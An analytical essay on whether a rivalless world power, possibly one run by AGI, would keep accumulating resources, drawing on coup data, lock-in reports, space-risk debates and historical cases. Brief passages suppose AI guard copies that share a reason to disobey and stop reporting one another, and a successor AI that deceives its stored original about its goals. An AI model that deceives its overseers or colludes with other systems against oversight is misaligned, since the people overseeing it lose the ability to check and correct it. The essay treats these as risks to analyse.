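A ruler has to trust other people with weapons, money and information, which they can use against him. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the roughly six decades after the Second World War. Members of the government or the army removed 205 of them, or 68%, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16.

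*Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites two other datasets that also record many coups. In one, coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits by national leaders between 1945 and 2015. The other lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. These totals differ so much that it is safer to read Svolik's 68% as "most" than as a precise figure. That figure is also the share of dictators' falls that were coups, not the yearly risk of one, and it leaves out dictators who died in office or stepped down under their own rules.

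Even so, foreign powers directly caused only about one in twenty of these falls. If a dictator's foreign enemies all disappeared, they could no longer overthrow him or help plotters at home, but the people around him could still remove him.

Many subordinates don't want the top job but pursue their own ends, like the officials in imperial China who kept part of the taxes they collected. A ruler can deter small thefts with fairly little enforcement. If an official could steal one year's salary but would lose 19 years' salary if caught, theft isn't worthwhile once the ruler catches more than one thief in 20. The same punishment would deter a general who could seize the whole state, worth perhaps 1,000 years' salary, only if the ruler would catch more than 98% of plotters. So a ruler has to keep the closest watch on the few people who command the most force.

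Distance makes it harder to prevent defection. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune. It takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If a colony rebels, the centre learns of it only when the light arrives. A force sent in response at half the speed of light then takes twice as long to reach the colony as the news took to reach the centre.

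The whole delay for the nearest star is just under 13 years. In that time, the output of a colony growing by 2% a year would rise by about 30%. At 100 light-years, the delay is 300 years, and the colony's output would grow about 400-fold. The centre's output may have grown as much, but the centre would have had to choose the size of its force 200 years before the fight. It could instead station guards beside every colony, but the guards would also be distant subordinates who could defect.

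### Copies that check one another

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could solve this problem. AGI is AI that can do almost all the work humans can. The report concludes that an institution run by AGI systems could keep pursuing its original goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it started with enough power to defend itself.

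Human institutions are prone to value drift, an unintended change in their final goals. Assadi traces much of it to death, because successors often disagree with the people they replace. Writing preserves only part of what the founders meant, and books get lost. An AGI needn't age, and its owners can copy it exactly. If its values drift anyway, they may be able to reset it to an earlier state.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how a power's founders could write a constitution, build an AGI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it, and give the AGI the power to do so. They could store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, in several places so that no single accident would destroy them all. They could also reload the original to check the systems then in charge, because it would not have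 had the centuries of experience that might have changed its successors.

Redundancy works extremely well against accidents that strike one copy at a time. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, independently of the others, and that the institution compares the copies every year and restores any that disagree with the majority. With five copies, the goals are lost only if at least three go wrong in the same year. The chance of exactly three is

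10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. The chances of four or five add almost nothing, so a majority fails about once in 100,000 years. With 11 copies, the chance is about 4 in 10 billion a year, and with 15 it is about one in 1.7 trillion. An agent with a 10-billion-year plan has to hold the yearly risk to about one in 95 billion, as we saw earlier, so 15 unreliable copies would be more than enough. Storing them would use a negligible part of a singleton's income.

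### Faults that all the copies share

This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a one in a million chance each year that the same fault corrupts every copy, perhaps because their designer made a mistake that shows up only in rare circumstances. Seven copies bring the total risk down to about 1.3 in a million a year, but adding more cannot bring it below one in a million. The institution could then expect to keep its goals for about a million years, one ten-thousandth of a 10-billion-year plan.

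Guards that share a design may also share a reason to disobey. If one concludes that its instructions are mistaken, the others are likely to conclude the same, which is a serious problem if they are supposed to report each other.

Using different designs would help. If two unrelated designs each had a one-in-a-million chance of a shared fault every year, both would fail in the same year only about once in a trillion years. But two designs may interpret the founders' goals slightly differently, and the institution would need a way to settle disputes between them. If one design always made the final decision, a fault in that design could still change the goals.

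Comparing copies can't detect persuasion either. An argument for changing the constitution will have the same effect on a thousand identical minds, so they will vote unanimously. Resetting them removes the effect only until they hear the argument again. The institution could ban any reasoning that might lead to a change of values, but, like the ban on criticism considered earlier, this could stop it from learning things it needs to know, such as how to use a new technology safely.

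Designing a more capable successor is even harder than copying, because the agent has to build a different mind with the same goals. It can wake the stored original and ask whether it approves of the new design, but the original may not understand the design, and a successor with other goals would have reason to deceive it. The task would be easier if an AI's goals were stored in a separate file that learning never changed, but Assadi doubts that future systems will be organized that way. If they resemble today's machine-learning systems, they may find their own code almost as hard to understand and modify as we find our brains.

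*AGI and Lock-in* makes a strong case that a singleton could stop its goals from decaying by accident. The paper's case that a singleton could keep its goals while learning and redesigning itself is weaker, because it relies on a future ability to read and check minds, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

### Members who hold something back

Some singletons would have no chain of command. Bostrom describes orders held together by shared values or a self-enforcing code, in which members cooperate because they prefer to or because they do better that way. Such an order has no ruling position to seize, but its members may cheat, leave or attack one another. Assadi, who lists strong coordination as one of the three ways to escape competition, draws on the political scientist James Fearon for two reasons why even rational parties fail to reach or keep agreements that would benefit them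 all.

One reason is private information. Suppose two states might fight over some territory, and a war would destroy a tenth of its value. If both believe the first state would win 60% of the time, the first expects 54% of the original value from fighting and the second expects 36%, so both would do better by dividing the territory 60 to 40. But if each believes its own chance of winning is 60%, each expects 54% from fighting, and no division can give both that much.

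Sharing what they know could correct the mistake, but it could also help the enemy. In Assadi's example, if the United States tried to prove that it could strike back after a nuclear attack, it might make its weapons easier to destroy. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else, might one day solve such problems. Reliable lie detectors might let leaders show how determined they are. But technology might also make deception easier, and he thinks nobody should be confident about which effect will be larger.

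The other reason is that a party may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. If the stronger state receives 60% of the territory, it becomes stronger still and may make new demands later. The weaker state can foresee this and may prefer to fight now.

Assadi describes two possible remedies. Each party could place a large sum in escrow and lose it if it broke the agreement, as Jon Hovi and others have proposed for environmental treaties. Or the parties could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement by themselves. All sides would need to trust the holder of the deposits in the first case and the robots' software in the second.

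A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it can be to trust jointly written software. The organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms-control group, imagined two states that had agreed to inspect each other's warheads before dismantling them. A program would compare each object with a real warhead and answer only yes or no. Contestants had to write a program that looked sound to expert judges but would pass fakes. The winning program analysed a different number of bytes in a real inspection, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A state using this trick could take credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

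Members who can't rule out such cheating have a reason to keep reserves. A simple model shows how much they might hold back. Suppose there are *n* equal members, and each puts a share *A* of its resources into arms. With probability *p* the agreement fails, and they fight over all the resources they have not put into arms, each winning a share in proportion to its own arms. If each member values resources linearly and expects the others to reason as it does, its best share is

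*A* = *p* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

If an alliance has a 10% chance of breaking down, each member keeps 5% of its resources in arms when there are two members, and 9.9% when there are a hundred. In a large alliance, the share kept in arms is therefore about equal to the chance of a breakdown. Such an alliance can spend nearly all its resources on what it values if its members trust it to last, but only about half if they think it is as likely to break down as not.

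Everyone in this model would be better off if nobody armed. But if the others had no weapons, a member with even a tiny hidden arsenal would win everything in a fight. Agreements to disarm completely therefore need the best inspectors. The model treats *p* as fixed, although visible reserves might change it by deterring attacks or arousing suspicion.

Members who want less from one another should find agreement easier. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's argument that wealth makes conflict less attractive if people become satisfied quickly enough, because a rich person gains little from robbing another. This would make conflict less likely in an alliance whose members have sharply diminishing returns, but members with linear value want the second galaxy as much as the first. Members who all shared a single final goal would have no conflicts of interest, though they could still disagree about facts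 or supervise joint work badly. Some writers expect AGIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi finds this unconvincing for the same reason he doubts that such systems could easily read themselves.

### A defector who could destroy everything

Reserves can protect a member against a neighbour who wants its territory, but not against one who can destroy the whole civilisation at once. Some writers think that settling space would eventually give someone that power.

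The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space makes human extinction more likely. *Space settlement and the time of perils* reports his warning that giant lasers might carry destructive energy across the inner solar system in about the time a ballistic missile takes to cross the Earth. He accepts that distance rules out such rapid attacks in the outer solar system and beyond. He is also said to regard a self-sustaining colony on Mars as a point of no return, because its culture would diverge from the Earth's and nobody on Earth could control what it did.

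Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, applies the argument to interstellar civilisations. Spreading out protects a civilisation from asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear wars, which each strike one place, but not from what Stone calls galactic existential risks, which can start anywhere and spread everywhere. Possible examples include self-replicating killer probes, "strange matter" that converts whatever it touches, and vacuum decay. Every independent star system is another place where someone might start such a catastrophe. If each of 100 billion systems had a one in a trillion chance of starting one every year, the civilisation would face a risk of nearly 10% a year.

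Vacuum decay is the most troubling of these because nobody could see it coming or defend against it. Stone thinks the most likely motive for triggering it would be a wish to end terrible suffering across a galaxy. A colony could also gain a great deal by threatening to trigger it, if others believed the threat. A world order that contained such a colony would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

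Physicists don't know whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts in quantum field theory and cosmology. Twenty replied, about a fifth of those asked. Stone's post puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%. Finnveden pointed out in a reply that the survey's 50% was the chance that it could happen at all, and that respondents thought it significantly less likely that technology could cause it.

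Stone answered that a sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden disagreed, and his counterexample seems logically right to me. Physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kg, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg of matter to build one from. A lower-energy vacuum might likewise be possible but beyond anyone's ability to create.

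Finnveden also doubted that probes or hostile AIs could destroy a technically advanced civilisation, because it could watch for such weapons and destroy them early. Another reader, Buck, expected people to find a way to enforce laws at a distance, for example by sending AI monitors with the colonists. A third hoped that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would put some colonies beyond the reach of any disaster, but a fourth corrected the calculation. Two probes that leave in opposite directions at 0.7 times the speed of light move apart at about 0.94 times the speed of light, measured from either one, so a bubble travelling at light speed could still catch both. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but for our group this may take more than 100 billion years.

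Stone says that to prevent all this, a government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every route to a galactic catastrophe, observe any activity that might lead to one and have the power to stop it, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. He remarks that some of these conditions amount to a description of God. He would ban interstellar travel until such a government was ready.

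He has since become less certain. In a sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, he puts the chance that galactic risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%, depending on the day, and leans towards thinking that space favours defenders. He also thinks the danger would shrink if advanced civilisations came to agree about morality, since they would only need to agree not to run experiments that could destroy everyone.

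The pessimists are right that a risk nobody can defend against grows with the number of independent powers able to cause it. But they have not shown that any such risk exists, and they may underrate what a government could do before the first ships leave. Stone suggests treating the colonists well as part of the solution, because a singleton that prevented extreme suffering would also remove what he sees as the main motive for destroying it. If the singleton values its members' welfare, some of its spending on what it values would then also protect it.

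### How much territory could it govern?

The share of resources that policing takes depends on what the police have to prevent. Ordinary supervision may take a roughly fixed share. If each supervisor can watch ten subordinates, every ten supervisors need a supervisor of their own, and so on up to the top. This adds up to about one supervisor for every nine workers, whether there are a thousand workers or 100 billion. But the chain of command grows from 3 levels to 11. If each level passes on 99% of orders correctly, about 97% of orders reach the workers correctly through 3 levels, and about 90% through 11.

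Members of an alliance who insist on watching one another directly have a harder task. If the alliance grows from ten members to a thousand, each has about a hundred times as many others to watch, and the number of pairs rises from 45 to almost 500,000. The members can avoid this by sharing an inspectorate, but then they have to trust it.

If any one system could destroy all the others, a singleton has to make every system safer each time it adds more, or the total risk will rise. To rule 100 billion systems at the same risk as one, it must divide the risk from each by 100 billion. Toby Ord, a philosopher who replied to Stone, thought that humanity might get its risk down to 1% a century without great difficulty. He was much less sure about one part in 10 trillion, the level each of 100 billion systems would need to reach to keep the total at 1%.

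The protection model from earlier gives a rough estimate of the resources needed for policing. If each 1% of a system's resources put into protection divides its risk by *e*, dividing the risk by 100 billion takes about 25%. A singleton could then rule the whole galaxy and keep three quarters of its resources for other uses. But if each division by *e* takes 10%, even a system that put everything into protection could divide its risk only by about 22,000. With linear value, the singleton would then do best to stop at about 8,100 systems and put 90% of their resources into policing, leaving the equivalent of 810 whole systems for other uses. If it put only half into policing, it could hold 148 systems at the same total risk, leaving the equivalent of 74. Stone's sequel calls using 90% of every system's resources for protection a squandering, but in this example using only half leaves much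 less for everything else.

Ord proposed a simple model in which a civilisation might want to stay far smaller than this. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. As long as one planet survives, its people can resettle the others. A civilisation with one planet has about a 10% risk of extinction per century, and a second planet reduces that to about 1%. The risk is lowest with about six planets, at roughly 7 in a million. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63% per century.

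Expanding past the safest number of planets produces more of whatever the singleton values, but in this model it also shortens the singleton's expected life enough to cancel the gain. Ten planets last for about 100,000 centuries on average, while a million planets last for about one, so both yield about a million planet-centuries. A singleton that values every planet-century equally, however many it has and however late they come, gains nothing by expanding beyond the first ten or so planets. It would do much better to make each planet safer, since halving the chance that a planet destroys the rest doubles the total. Expansion does help if something else would end the singleton's world sooner, because with only 1,000 centuries available, ten planets can yield no more than 10,000 planet-centuries.

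A singleton could also limit the power of its colonies instead of their number. Stone's sequel considers capping each civilisation's resources below what it would need to cause a catastrophe. An enforcer with far more resources would step in if any civilisation broke the limit or if several tried to pool their shares. The civilisations could not use the enforcer's large reserve, though Stone notes that the enforcer could use it for good ends whenever it had nobody to restrain. But the enforcer might drift from its purpose or cause a catastrophe itself. If the civilisations policed the cap together instead, a few that thought it foolish could join forces and break it.

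Ord suggests settlements that could not cause a catastrophe. Their people might have only simple technology, or live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. Other star systems might contain only machines that gathered energy or produced happiness. A singleton could then use a whole galaxy while keeping the number of independent powers very small. It would still need machines to run the virtual worlds and harvest the stars, and those machines would control enough energy to be dangerous if the goals copied into them shared a fault.

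## What have states and firms done when their rivals fell away?

The arguments so far concern the best choice for an agent without rivals. Real rulers and managers may behave differently when the pressure on them eases. No power has ever been completely without rivals, but some companies, states and empires have escaped one of their main threats. They could then keep building up their strength, spend the savings on things they or their citizens wanted, or become less careful.

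### Managers protected from takeover

The managers of a large American company usually own very little of it, so they may want things that its shareholders don't. In the 1980s, managers who neglected the shareholders risked a hostile takeover, in which a "raider" bought control against their wishes and could dismiss them. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed "business combination" laws that made such takeovers harder. Raiders often paid for a takeover by selling some of the company's assets. The laws blocked such sales for three to five years unless the board had agreed before the raider acquired a large stake, which gave managers something close to a veto.

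Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear. Each law covered the companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were, so the researchers could compare protected and unprotected companies' factories in the same place. This helped them separate the effect of a law from that of a local boom or recession. Suppose that two factories stand in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. Delaware's 1988 law protected only the first company, although both factories faced the same local economy. The study covered about 1,000 manufacturing companies and used more than 220,000 yearly records of individual factories from 1976 to 1995.

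If managers wanted to build empires, the protected companies should have grown, but their capital, employment and output did not change significantly, and neither did investment in existing plants. In a typical year, the companies closed or sold about 9 of every 100 plants, and about 6.5 of every 100 were newly built or bought. After the laws, both figures fell by about two.

Production workers' wages rose by about 1% and office workers' by about 4%. Productivity fell by a little over one percentile, so a plant in the middle of its industry would have slipped behind about 51% of the others. The yearly return on capital, which averaged 21%, fell by about 0.8 percentage points.

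These managers seem to have avoided difficult decisions. Closing a plant means laying people off and facing their union, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting other managers. They may have paid higher wages to avoid conflict with workers. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this the "quiet life", after the economist John Hicks, who suggested in 1935 that a quiet life is the best of all monopoly profits. The only sign of empire building they found was a rise of roughly a tenth in employment at head offices and other support offices.

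The changes did not begin before the laws passed, and most were largest two or more years afterwards, which suggests that the laws caused them. But the rise in production workers' wages is no longer statistically significant if the comparison includes only states that eventually passed a law, and the fall in the return on capital nearly disappears if the analysis allows large and small plants to follow different trends. The falls in plant openings and closures remain in both cases.

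This is good evidence that protected managers do not automatically keep expanding their companies. But the laws protected only the managers' jobs, and their companies still had to compete for customers. The managers were therefore more like a ruler who no longer fears a coup than a state whose enemies have disappeared.

The results also describe the average manager. Bertrand and Mullainathan contrast them with a study by Lewellen, Loderer and Rosenfeld of managers who bought other companies, a group that contains more empire builders than usual. The stock market reacted worst to these purchases when the managers owned little of their own company, as we would expect if they were building empires at the shareholders' expense. A singleton might be unusual in the same way, since whoever won a contest for world power would probably care more about expansion than the average manager of a manufacturing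 company.

### The United States after the Soviet collapse

The United States lost its main military rival when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. US military spending fell from roughly 6% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the later 1980s to about 3% by the end of the 1990s. The military budget itself shrank by less than half, because the economy grew.

The money saved is hard to trace. The federal budget went from a deficit of more than 4% of GDP in 1992 to a surplus of about 2% in 2000. Lower military spending accounts for perhaps a quarter of the change, and rising tax receipts for much of the rest. When a government borrows less, more of the country's savings are available for private investment. Some of the "peace dividend" therefore probably went into accumulating capital instead of military power, so a country that cuts military spending isn't necessarily spending more on its final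 goals.

The fall also did not last. In September 2001 a terrorist network attacked the United States, which then invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, two much weaker states. These conflicts led it to reverse more than half of the earlier cut, raising military spending to nearly 5% of GDP around 2010. Spending fell back to between 3% and 4% later in the decade.

The American case shows that a state can arm much less once its main rival has gone, but not how far a singleton would disarm. Even when its military spending reached its low point after that, the United States spent far more than any other country, and it still had allies to defend and rivals with nuclear weapons. A singleton would not have those reasons to arm, but it would have to police the whole world, which the United States did not have to do.

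### One empire and many states

China's record is much longer. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled the land from the Mongolian steppe to the South China Sea for 1,008 years, while no empire after Rome held much of Europe for more than a few decades. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) examines how this difference affected armies and taxes.

One model represents a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. Each state taxes the people in its territory and pays for an army, which is weaker the further it is from the capital. The border between two rival states falls where their armies are equally strong, so each can gain taxpayers by arming. If there is no threat from outside the continent, a lone empire spends nothing on its army, while two rival states still arm.

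If outsiders threaten the continent, the empire arms too, but it protects only as many people as it must to prevent a revolution. Keeping some subjects content with lower taxes may be cheaper than protecting them. Rival states may already have armies large enough to prevent a revolution, in which case they don't have this reason to lower taxes.

The tax records fit this prediction. They show central government revenue in grams of silver per person:

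| | 1700 | 1750 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10.4 | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| European average | 52.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| England | 91.9 | 109.1 | 172.3 |

Silver may have bought more in China, but measuring taxes against the cost of bare subsistence gives a similar result. In 1750, taxes came to 27% of that cost in Europe and 6% in China. Part of the rise in European central government taxes replaced dues that people had paid to lords, churches and towns, so the total burden rose by less than the table suggests.

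For most of this history, China had a dangerous neighbour. Steppe nomads attacked about 2.5 times a decade on average. Beijing or Changan, both towards the exposed northern frontier, was the capital for about 84% of the years of unified rule.

China came closest to having no rivals in 1755, when the Qing dynasty conquered the Zunghar khanate, the last major nomadic empire in Asia. Ko and colleagues note that Qing military spending, adjusted for prices, then fell steadily until the 1850s. These cuts may have been reasonable given the threats the Qing knew about, but they left the empire poorly prepared for a rival that came by sea. Britain defeated it in the Opium War of 1839–42, and the Taiping Rebellion, which began in 1850, nearly overthrew the dynasty.

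Outside enemies may also have helped hold the Chinese empire together. From 220 BC to AD 1839, each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run rise of 6 to 8 percentage points in the chance that China was unified. Ko and colleagues argue that this is because a large state can more easily pay for defence against one severe threat. They cannot rule out every other cause, and unity was slightly less likely in the decade of the attack. If they are right, a world power with no outside enemy would lack one of the forces that kept China united, and might have to spend more to keep its regions from breaking away.

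Low taxes probably helped China's population grow from less than 150 million in 1650 to over 400 million in 1850. There is no evidence that living standards fell much before the middle of the nineteenth century. What people saved on taxes thus seems to have supported many more lives at about the same standard of living. Someone who values the number of people alive could count this as a large gain, but it would be very small to someone who cares only about how well each person lives.

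### Taxes that the emperor could not raise

Chinese taxes may also have been low because the emperors could not safely raise them. Sng (2014), in *Size and dynastic decline*, argues that the rulers of such a large country could not watch their officials closely enough to prevent extortion, so they had to keep taxes low to avoid a revolt against the combined burden of taxes and extortion.

Suppose peasants revolt if they lose more than 30% of their income. If officials extort 10%, the ruler can tax up to 20%. If they are harder to monitor and extort 20%, he can tax only 10%. In the model in a 2011 draft of the article, economic growth can make this problem worse. The ruler has more income to tax, but officials also have more to gain from extortion. If they are hard enough to monitor, he may have to lower the tax rate so much that he collects less than he did when the country was poorer.

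The Qing state had difficulty monitoring its officials. In 1853, news that rebels had taken the city of Wuchang, about 1,000 km away, took eight days to reach Beijing. China had one civilian official for every 11,250 people in 1750, while sixteenth-century England had one royal official for every 4,000. Unification also seems to have reduced local government. The three rival empires of sixth-century China had about 2,300 counties between them, but there were only 1,255 after the Sui dynasty reunited the country.

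Sng cites an estimate that in the early nineteenth century each of China's 1,500 county magistrates collected about 30,000 taels of silver a year beyond his legal income (a tael was about 37 grams). That adds up to 45 million taels a year, compared with the roughly 40 million in tax silver that reached the state each year in the 1840s. Sng accepts that the estimate may be inaccurate. But even if officials took as much as the state did in 1750, the total would have been only about 24 grams of silver per person, less than half the European average. Extortion therefore explains where some of the money went, but it does not show that Chinese taxpayers paid as much as Europeans.

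Sng finds that the state also gradually cut public services in the second half of the eighteenth century, before the large rebellions that began in 1796. The timing suggests that a shortage of revenue caused the cuts. Sng dates the revenue peak to early in the century, while Sng and Moriguchi date the contraction to after 1750. In the silver figures above, revenue per person fell by about 22% between 1750 and 1780.

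Japan was also mostly at peace in this period and faced little danger from abroad. According to Sng and Moriguchi, its government taxed more and provided more local public goods per person than China's did, and its revenue kept pace with its population. A lack of strong rivals therefore did not by itself produce a weak state with few services. Japan was much smaller, and its rulers could supervise tax collectors more easily.

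### Would a singleton behave in the same way?

The protected companies opened fewer plants, and the United States and the Qing cut their military spending. This is some evidence that organisations do not keep building at the old rate out of habit, but much weaker evidence that they spend what they save on their final goals. Where we can see who gained, it was often people inside the organisation, such as office staff and county magistrates. The companies probably also became less efficient.

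Even this limited pattern may not carry over to a singleton, because all these organisations still had rivals, which kept some pressure on them to arm and invest. A singleton could cut that spending further, but with no competitor to expose its mistakes, it could also become far more wasteful.

The people in charge also had short lives and shorter terms of office. In the earlier example with linear value and a fixed end date, an agent that can earn 2% a year should stop investing when 50 years remain. The six Qing emperors who ruled between 1644 and 1850 reigned for about 34 years on average. With a reign of that length, an emperor who cared only about what he could do with his resources while in power would do best to start spending at once, even if he valued every additional unit equally. An immortal ruler with the same values might invest for thousands of years. Concern for his heirs would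 make an emperor more patient, but company managers and elected presidents usually have less reason to look so far ahead.

The periods of reduced pressure were also short. Bertrand and Mullainathan follow companies for at most ten years after a law, and American military spending began to rise again about ten years after the Soviet collapse. Qing military spending fell for about a century. None of these records is long enough to test the prediction, made in several of the saving examples, that the switch to spending comes only after thousands of years.

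The quiet life also depends on managers finding it tiring to open and close factories. A world government run by people might slow down for the same reason, but a machine built to compute more digits of pi would not slow down unless its designers had given it something like a dislike of effort.

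## Might accumulation itself have become the goal?

A singleton might keep accumulating resources after its rivals are gone because it has come to value accumulation itself, just as a baker who cares more about making money than about sailing won't go sailing when her competitor closes. A singleton will probably have come to power by winning a contest among states, companies or machines, and that contest may have favoured those who wanted power for its own sake. Such a winner would have no reason to stop accumulating when the contest ended.

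Assadi raises this problem for any civilisation that hopes to put off choosing its future. Competition can change what people value, so if they eventually bring it under control, they will choose with whatever values they have by then. He suggests that settlers competing for space might lose every goal that didn't help them claim more of it, much as whales lost their feet once feet stopped being useful.

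An agent with power-maximising values, such as a locust, doesn't have to choose between reinvesting and spending, because using output to grow already serves its final goal. In the earlier saving models, it would therefore never switch from reinvesting to spending. It would stop growing only when there was nothing left to take, or when it needed all its output to keep what it already had.

But a contest rewards having more than the others, which is not quite the same as having as much as possible. An agent that wants the largest possible share of the world's power has all of it once it becomes a singleton. It might still guard its position obsessively, but it would want distant galaxies only for protection. An agent that wants the largest possible amount of power would want the galaxies anyway. Both agents behave in much the same way while they have rivals, so the fact that an agent won is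 little evidence of which kind it is.

### How a means becomes an end

Carlsmith thinks that selection gradually pushes agents towards power-maximising values. A questioner at his 2025 talk pointed out that there are no complete locusts today and that the first ones will be "half-locusts". Carlsmith replied that the pressure would still exist, since an agent may gain an advantage as soon as it starts to value useful things for their own sake. One plausible reason is that such an agent is never tempted to spend its resources.

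In human history, means have often become ends. Food, sex and status helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people now want all three for their own sake. But evolution gave humans a mix of particular desires rather than a general desire for descendants or power, and those desires also lead people to use contraception, enter monasteries and study abstract mathematics.

Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will come to know directly and abstractly that they simply value having more descendants. A set of habits can serve a creature well in the environment that shaped it, but in varied and changing environments, a creature that knows what it is trying to achieve can better work out how to achieve it. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

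On his account, a world government wouldn't stop this by itself. If the government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who gain influence over it in a democracy and those who please the ruler in an autocracy. So even a singleton whose founders loved music and friendship could gradually fill with members who treated both as ways of getting permission to reproduce.

Hanson sees only one way to avoid this, which is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He also fears "rot", in which a civilisation clings to its old values while its influence falls further and further below what it could have been. He doesn't think the attempt is worth it. In a later note he adds that there may be many equilibria, including some in which maximising reproduction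 also serves other values, but that these might be hard to maintain.

Hanson has since changed his mind "somewhat". In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. The values people declare show which groups they belong to and attract allies, so different people benefit from declaring different values. He therefore expects the values of highly evolved beings to look less alien than he had thought. But this revision concerns the values such beings would consciously embrace, not the priorities that guide their actions. A singleton could sincerely praise art and leisure while putting nearly all its output into growth.

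A reader of the later post asked what the descendants are supposed to be. Few people would be pleased to have a million children who were mindless frogs, so anyone who wants descendants also needs a standard for what counts as one. That standard is a further value, and it limits how much growth the agent will accept. Selection may loosen the standard, because an agent that counts more kinds of successor as its own has more ways to multiply. But selection can't loosen it completely, since successors that don't inherit the wish to multiply will leave fewer successors.

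### Is power the only goal that lasts?

The philosopher Nick Land makes a much stronger claim than Hanson. He rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant mind could want nothing but paperclips. Land and Bostrom both accept that some means are useful for almost any goal, an idea Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro calls the tendencies to pursue these means "drives", and lists self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement.

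Land thinks these drives are the only real purposes. Malcolm Pollack quotes Land's central claim in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017): "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, every final goal in nature began as a useful means that grew out of proportion. Land expects the process to end with intelligence, the means that improves all other means. A mind that works above all on becoming more intelligent should eventually defeat any mind that limits its own improvement for the sake of something else.

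According to Jessica Taylor's *Book Review Xenosystems* (2024), Land applies the same idea to economic life and argues that modernity reverses means and ends. He thinks people build tools and markets to meet their needs, but the growth of resources then becomes a goal that governs the whole society. If Land is right, a singleton that grew out of a modern economy would have started with accumulation as its goal.

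Pollack accepts that nature may have produced all our values in the way Land describes, but he doesn't think this settles what anyone should want. If there are no purposes beyond nature, he argues, he is free to choose his own, and he might choose to love his neighbour. This seems right, since we can learn that friendship began as a means of survival and still value it for its own sake. Land's history also supports only half of his conclusion. It suggests that means often become ends, but the ends that natural selection has produced so far include sweetness, play and curiosity, and they have not converged on intelligence.

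Omohundro's list of drives also includes goal preservation, which creates another difficulty for Land. An agent that wants paperclips has reason to become more intelligent, but also to make sure it still wants paperclips afterwards. If Land takes the drives seriously, he needs to explain why the others should override this one.

Land's explanation is that no agent can both keep its values safe and think as well as it might. In a familiar thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want anyone to die. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee, because he could follow the reasoning behind the changes only after taking it. If he refuses, somebody else will take the pill and outcompete him.

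That is a serious dilemma for an agent with rivals. But a singleton can refuse the pill without falling behind anyone. It can spend a thousand years studying smaller doses, or never take the pill if it is already intelligent enough to stay safe.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates Land's position as a claim about which minds would win. A machine that wants paperclips has to preserve its concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes completely. It must keep treating the goal as final after discovering that the goal came from an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. All this takes effort, so a machine that directly values intelligence and freedom of action should have an advantage. One reader objected that ants thrive without much intelligence, and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might beat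 a few brilliant ones. The reply was that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt to it.

The essay calls lock-in by a singleton the best objection to its argument. It answers that a singleton would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants. But this only shows that intelligence would remain useful as a means. In the earlier protection example, an agent did best to put about 4% of its resources into safety and spend the rest on its goal, and spending that 4% on safety would not make the agent lose sight of the goal. The essay concedes that its view would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a crude goal before selection had time to act.

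Taylor's position lies between Bostrom's and Land's. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she argues against orthogonality and credits Land with inspiring many of her thoughts. In her view, minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that change with learning and values that don't, so she expects some values to shift as a mind becomes more intelligent. This is a reason to expect a singleton's goals to change, but not to expect them to become a desire for power.

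### Can an agent compete without changing its values?

An agent that competes first and spends later, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, might keep its values through a long contest. Selection acts on what contestants do, not why they do it, so it removes those who spend too early but not those who plan to spend afterwards. If this reasoning holds, competition stops shaping values once agents are sophisticated enough to plan this way, and the goals they have then could last indefinitely.

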